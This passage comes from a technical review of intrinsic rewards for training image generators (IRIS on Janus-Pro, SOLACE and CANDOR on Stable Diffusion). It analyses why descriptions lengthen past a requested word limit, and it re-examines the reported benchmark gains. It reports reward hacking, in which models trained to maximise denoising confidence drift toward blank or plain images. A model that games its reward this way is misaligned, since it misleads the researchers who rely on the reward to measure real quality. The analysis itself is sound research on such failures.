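The instruction sets a limit of 50 words. The untrained model's text for the keyboard is mostly an announcement that a concise 50-word visualisation will follow, and only seven words describe the keyboard. By step 800, all three descriptions are well over the limit, so the model has become worse at following this part of its instructions. None of the image benchmarks measures this effect.

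Three examples can't establish how much descriptions lengthen on average. Chen and colleagues give no token counts and don't report whether the growth levels off. They allow up to 1,024 tokens for a completion, so a description of about 100 words is probably not close to any technical limit.

The reward for uncertainty may not be the cause of the growth. Jiang and colleagues print four pairs of descriptions from before and after training on external rewards, and these also lengthen, from 30 to 108 words, 47 to 81, 47 to 103, and 17 to 56. On average they become about two and a half times as long, compared with more than four times for the three IRIS examples. The samples are too small and the prompts too different to show that IRIS lengthens descriptions more, but they suggest that training Janus-Pro in two stages often lengthens descriptions, whichever reward the researchers use.

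GRPO's division by answer length is unlikely to be the cause of the longer descriptions. Jiang and colleagues instead average the loss over all the tokens in a group, partly to limit the influence of very long descriptions, but their model's descriptions still grew longer. The division also has less effect in IRIS than in mathematics, because every answer includes the same number of image tokens.

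### A formula that should shorten descriptions

The reward as printed makes the growth in description length harder to explain. It sums the negative of self-certainty over tokens, and self-certainty is never below zero, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. This puts longer descriptions at a disadvantage.

Some invented numbers show how large the disadvantage could be. Suppose an image has 500 tokens with an average self-certainty of 4, and the tokens of its description average 15. A 20-token description gives a reward of

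$$-(20 \times 15 + 500 \times 4) = -2{,}300$$

while a 120-token description gives −3,800. To make up the difference, the longer description would have to reduce the average self-certainty of the image tokens from 4 to 1. With these numbers, adding ten words of one token each costs as much reward as raising the self-certainty of every image token by 0.3. The reward would depend more on the length of the text than on the picture, and training should shorten the descriptions.

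Averaging over all the tokens wouldn't remove this problem if text tokens are more certain than image tokens. The rewards would be −4.4 and −6.1, so the shorter description would still score higher. If the program averaged the text and the image separately and added the results, both rewards would be −19 and length would have no direct effect. The model could then score higher by adding detail that might continue in many ways, such as colours, materials and moods. This method of averaging would fit the examples, but it doesn't match the formula.

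The first version of the paper has a different problem. It defines self-certainty as $-\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$ and negative self-certainty as the negative of that, so the two minus signs cancel. As printed, the reward favours certainty and, because it is a sum of positive terms, length. In the example, the longer description would score 3,800 and the shorter one 2,300. This is probably a misprint, since the formula for the comparison with entropy has the intended sign. But the two signs have opposite effects on length, so the formula can't explain the growth until someone has checked it against the code. Chen and colleagues promise to release the code on publication, which should settle both the sign and the averaging.

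The growth could also come from the image part of the reward. A description with more objects, textures and background leads to a busier picture, whose tokens are harder to predict. Longer descriptions would also score higher with external scorers because they are more likely to mention everything in the prompt. If the program really uses a sum, either effect would have to outweigh the reward lost to the extra tokens.

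### Is a fuller description reasoning?

Writing a description can require an inference that anyone can check and that the picture depends on. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located. Their trained model identifies the flower as a tulip in its description and then draws one. The untrained model doesn't produce a valid image when it draws directly from the prompt.

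Other descriptions require no inference but are still useful for planning, because they keep track of what the prompt requested. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts lists a red train, a blue bowl, a green flower and a yellow cake. The untrained model's description leaves out the bowl, although Jiang and colleagues state that this description includes every object. The trained model's description mentions all four and gives each a place in the scene.

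The IRIS examples contain no comparable inference, because each prompt already names the objects. At step 800, the keyboard description adds a white screen, a faint grid pattern and a remark that the image contains no extraneous text. Most of this is decoration, and the prompt did not ask for a screen.

In the couch example, the longer description adds errors as well as decoration. The prompt specifies only one relationship, that the couch is below the plant, and both the untrained model and the model at step 400 describe it correctly. The 109-word version goes through colour, texture, shape, background and position in turn, but it states that the two are underneath one another and later places the plant in front of the couch. It also describes both as green before calling the couch light brown, and gives the plant a leafy texture but no visible leaves.

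This example isn't typical of the images, since GenEval's score for position rose from 0.52 to 0.66 with the 1B model. Longer descriptions may help on average even when some are incoherent. Some of the gain on WISE may also come from real inferences like the one about the tulip. Researchers could check for these by counting how often the description names the object that a WISE prompt only hints at, before and after training. They could also separate the effect of length from that of training by asking the untrained model for 100-word descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found that its ordinary descriptions helped very little, but those in their examples had only 17 to 47 words.

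Other methods come closer to reasoning in the usual sense, where a model can notice and correct a mistake. *Janus-Pro-R1* (Pan et al., 2025) uses supervised examples to teach a model to produce a chain of thought for image generation, then applies reinforcement learning. It presents generation as an iterative process in which the model uses its understanding of images to improve the images it generates. An IRIS model, by contrast, writes its description once and draws the picture without checking either.

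*Read It Back* (2026) includes a version that uses the same understanding as a reward, with the part of the model that interprets images scoring the pictures that another part generates. Such a reward could detect a plant in the wrong place if the model can recognize the error, but negative self-certainty can't, because the model may be just as uncertain when it generates the plant in front of the couch as when it generates the plant above it.

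## Diffusion image generators: rewarding a model for denoising its own images

Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, but many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. These diffusion and flow models write no chain of thought, so experiments on them can test whether an intrinsic reward can replace an outside judge of images, but not how it affects reasoning length. Kim and Cho report that rewarding such a model for high confidence improved its images, although Janus-Pro improved when its certainty fell. Later work suggests that Kim and Cho's confidence score mostly measures how plain an image is.

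### How these models draw

Kim and Cho's main model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model with 2.5 billion parameters. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder later turns into pixels. In the model's original training, a program mixes the latent $z_0$ of a real image with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level $t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, which points from the image towards the noise. To generate a new image with this model, the program starts from pure noise and takes 40 small steps opposite to the predicted velocity.

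A diffusion model adjusts the whole image at each step, and its network outputs a direction for that adjustment instead of a probability for each possible token, so self-certainty and token entropy can't be computed. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) points out that diffusion models also never explicitly represent their distribution over whole images.

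GRPO needs random choices with known probabilities, but the sampling procedure above is deterministic after the initial noise. Kim and Cho therefore use an adaptation called Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh noise at every step, so that each step is a draw from a normal distribution. GRPO can then compute its probability ratios, but the distribution doesn't provide a measure of confidence, because the noise schedule fixes its width, and therefore its entropy, to be the same for every image.

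### Adding noise and removing it again

Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE, tests how well the model can denoise an image it has just drawn. The program mixes the finished latent with $K$ samples of random noise and measures the model's average error:

$$E_t(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\big\| v_\theta(z_t^{(m)}, t, c) + z_0 - \epsilon^{(m)} \big\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity. Adding $z_0$ to it gives the model's estimate of the noise, which the formula compares with the noise actually added. The reward is

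$$S = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log\big(E_t(c) + \delta\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of noise levels tested and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The quantity inside the norm is the same error that the model learned to minimise in its original training. SOLACE in effect rewards the model for drawing images on which its own training loss is low.

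The prompts describe scenes that contain specific text, such as a motto on a postage stamp. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images, and the program tests each one with eight noise samples at five noise levels. The model being trained scores its own images, which worked better than scoring them with a frozen copy.

In Kim and Cho's tests, the GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The OCR score, which measures how closely the text in an image matches the requested text, rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from four models of human preference barely changed, and one fell slightly, although the paper claims gains on every metric. In a study, 40 participants preferred the trained model's images overall for both realism and match to the prompt. The OCR gain depended on the training prompts, and the score was only 0.62 after training on GenEval's prompts instead.

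To justify the reward, Kim and Cho show that it rises along with image quality as they move from 10 denoising steps to 10 steps with classifier-free guidance, and then to 20 steps with guidance. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt. But GRPO compares images generated from the same prompt with the same settings, and this test doesn't show that the better images among those get higher rewards.

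### Blank images and blurred photographs

An image without texture is easy to denoise, and a model can learn to exploit this. In some of Kim and Cho's runs, the confidence score surged and the model started producing blank or textureless images. This happened when they trained on more than 60% of the drawing steps or drew the training images without guidance. A KL penalty alone did not prevent it, so they train only on the last 60% of the steps and use guidance when drawing the images. Training was also unstable with 32 images per prompt. GenEval fell to 0.61 and OCR to 0.51, both below the untrained model's scores.

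Earlier work on likelihood gave a reason to expect this. A diffusion model doesn't output an image's likelihood, but a program can estimate it with extra computation. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that searches for high-likelihood images. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a test photograph always raised its likelihood. For one model, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. They had deliberately blurred most of these images, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary images. A weighted sum of denoising errors gives a bound on the likelihood, so a reward for low error probably also favors simple images.

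### The same checkpoints, measured again

In *CANDOR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) ran their own tests of the published SOLACE models. The table compares their scores with the original ones. The lower rows are for models that started from ones other researchers had already trained on an external reward with Flow-GRPO. PickScore is one of the human-preference models.

| Model | GenEval, Kim and Cho | OCR, Kim and Cho | GenEval, Lee and colleagues | OCR, Lee and colleagues |
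|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Untrained, then SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| PickScore reward | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| PickScore reward, then SOLACE | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GenEval reward | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GenEval reward, then SOLACE | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| OCR reward | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| OCR reward, then SOLACE | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

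Kim and Cho conclude that SOLACE repairs damage from external rewards, because skills that the external reward had not targeted improved each time. Their strongest case is the model trained on PickScore, whose GenEval score rose from 0.54 to 0.77. Lee and colleagues measured the same model at 0.75 before SOLACE and 0.72 after, so there was no damage to repair. In their tests, SOLACE did not improve any of these scores when rounded to two decimal places.

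Kim and Cho's result for a larger model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, also starts from a low score. They report that GenEval rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but they also quote a published score of 0.71 for the model before their training, and Lee and colleagues measured 0.70. On FLUX.1-Dev, a flow model with a different design, the GenEval score stayed at 0.66 and the OCR score rose from 0.61 to 0.65.

### Which of two images scores higher?

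Lee and colleagues next tested what the score measures within a group of images for the same prompt. They generated 16 images per prompt with the untrained model and took every same-prompt pair in which one image was more correct. The absolute score $S$ was higher for the more correct image in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on OCR, which is about chance. Its correlation with image file size was −0.75 on GenEval and −0.74 on OCR. File size is a rough measure of visual complexity, so the score mainly ranked images by how plain they were, with plainer images scoring higher.

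Replacing the prompt with an empty one made almost no difference, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. $S$ picked the better image slightly more often with the weaker guidance used in training (55% of pairs) and on other prompts (52%).

Their alternative, CANDOR, compares the error with the prompt, $E_t(c)$, to the error with an empty prompt, $E_t(\varnothing)$, using the same noise for both:

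$$D_t = \log\big(E_t(\varnothing) + \delta\big) - \log\big(E_t(c) + \delta\big)$$

The program standardises $D_t$ across the batch at each noise level and averages the results to get the reward. A detailed background makes denoising harder with or without the prompt, so it should affect both errors. An object that the prompt mentions should be easier to denoise with the prompt than without it.

Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube beside a blue ball. One image shows only a cube on a blank background, and the other shows both objects on a cluttered desk. With invented errors at a single noise level, the scores are:

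| Image | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Absolute score $S$ | Contrastive score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube alone, blank background | 0.202 | 0.200 | 1.61 | 0.010 |
| Cube and ball, cluttered desk | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.92 | 0.049 |

The plain image gets the higher absolute score because its errors are about half as large. The correct image gets the higher contrastive score because the prompt reduces its error by about 5%, compared with 1% for the plain image. In a GRPO group of only these two images, the absolute score would give the plain image an advantage of +1 and the correct image −1, and the contrastive score would reverse them.

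If extra clutter doubled both errors of the second image, $S$ would fall to 0.22 but $D$ would stay at 0.049. The cancellation is exact only when difficulty multiplies the errors. If the clutter instead added 0.1 to each error, $D$ would fall to 0.039, so some preference for plain images could remain. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, however, $D$ barely correlated with file size (0.12 and 0.11), and the slight correlation favoured detail.

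Han and colleagues' self-aligned reward for text uses the same idea, but a language model trained on that reward alone learned to write very short answers. An image generator working at a fixed resolution can't increase its reward by making its output smaller.

### What the contrastive reward achieves

$D$ ranked the better image higher in only 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on OCR, about as often as self-certainty ranked the better of two text answers to the same question higher. The signal is also small, since on a fixed set of images the prompt lowered the untrained model's error by only about 2% on average.

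Nevertheless, when Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on $D$ alone, with the settings that Kim and Cho report, the OCR score rose from 0.626 to 0.704 and all four preference scores improved. GenEval rose only from 0.687 to 0.706, a difference small enough to be chance. Stronger guidance without training also exaggerates the effect of the prompt, but it did not produce the same gains, and its best OCR score was 0.644.

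They also trained a model on $S$ with the same recipe. It scored far below the untrained model, with 0.474 on GenEval and 0.446 on OCR, and its images became simpler. The average file size for GenEval prompts fell from 334 to 213 kibibytes, whereas training on $D$ raised it to 374. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding low error leads to plain images. But the published SOLACE model did not deteriorate this way, and the reason is unclear. One difference is that Kim and Cho test all the images in a group with the same noise, while Lee and colleagues draw new noise for each image. Drawing new noise should make the scores less precise, but it doesn't explain a drift towards plain images.

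A model could exploit $D$ by getting worse at denoising without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by having the trained model score a fixed set of images from the untrained one. The error without the prompt had fallen slightly, so the model had not exploited $D$ this way.

CANDOR also worked when applied after training on external rewards, though some scores fell. For the model already trained on PickScore, it raised PickScore from 23.47 to 23.55 and OCR from 0.73 to 0.76, but lowered GenEval from 0.75 to 0.74. The model trained on GenEval lost two points on that benchmark. CANDOR has been tested on only one base model, and it needs two predictions for every noise sample instead of one.

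### Confidence for one kind of model, uncertainty for the other

Janus-Pro may have improved with the opposite reward because the two measures differ. Self-certainty is based on the model's predictions while it generates an image, and denoising error is calculated from the finished image. But both are high for plain images, so this difference doesn't resolve the conflict.

Kim and Cho's safeguards explain part of it. When they trained on too many steps, rewarding confidence produced textureless images, much as it produced plain ones in Janus-Pro. The early steps largely determine the composition, so training only on later steps probably limits how much the model can simplify a picture.

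The choice of benchmark may matter too. A requested word has one correct spelling, so rewarding confidence might help a model write text in an image, as it can help in mathematics. Chen and colleagues' results on TIIF-Bench, a test of how well images follow instructions, are inconclusive. With short prompts, rewarding uncertainty raised the text score from 0.10 to 0.16 for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

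The simplest explanation is that SOLACE's gains are smaller than Kim and Cho report, or absent. If Lee and colleagues' measurements are right, little conflict remains, because rewarding confidence by itself favours plain images in both kinds of model. This doesn't mean that diffusion models should be rewarded for uncertainty, since Lee and colleagues expect that reversing the sign of $S$ would favour complex images, whether or not they fit the prompt.

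The same objection could apply to Janus-Pro, where rewarding uncertainty may help mainly by counteracting a preference for plain images. Researchers could test this by training Janus-Pro on a contrastive reward, the difference between the log-probabilities of its image tokens with and without the prompt. If this worked better than rewarding uncertainty, the useful signal would be the prompt's effect on those probabilities rather than the uncertainty itself.
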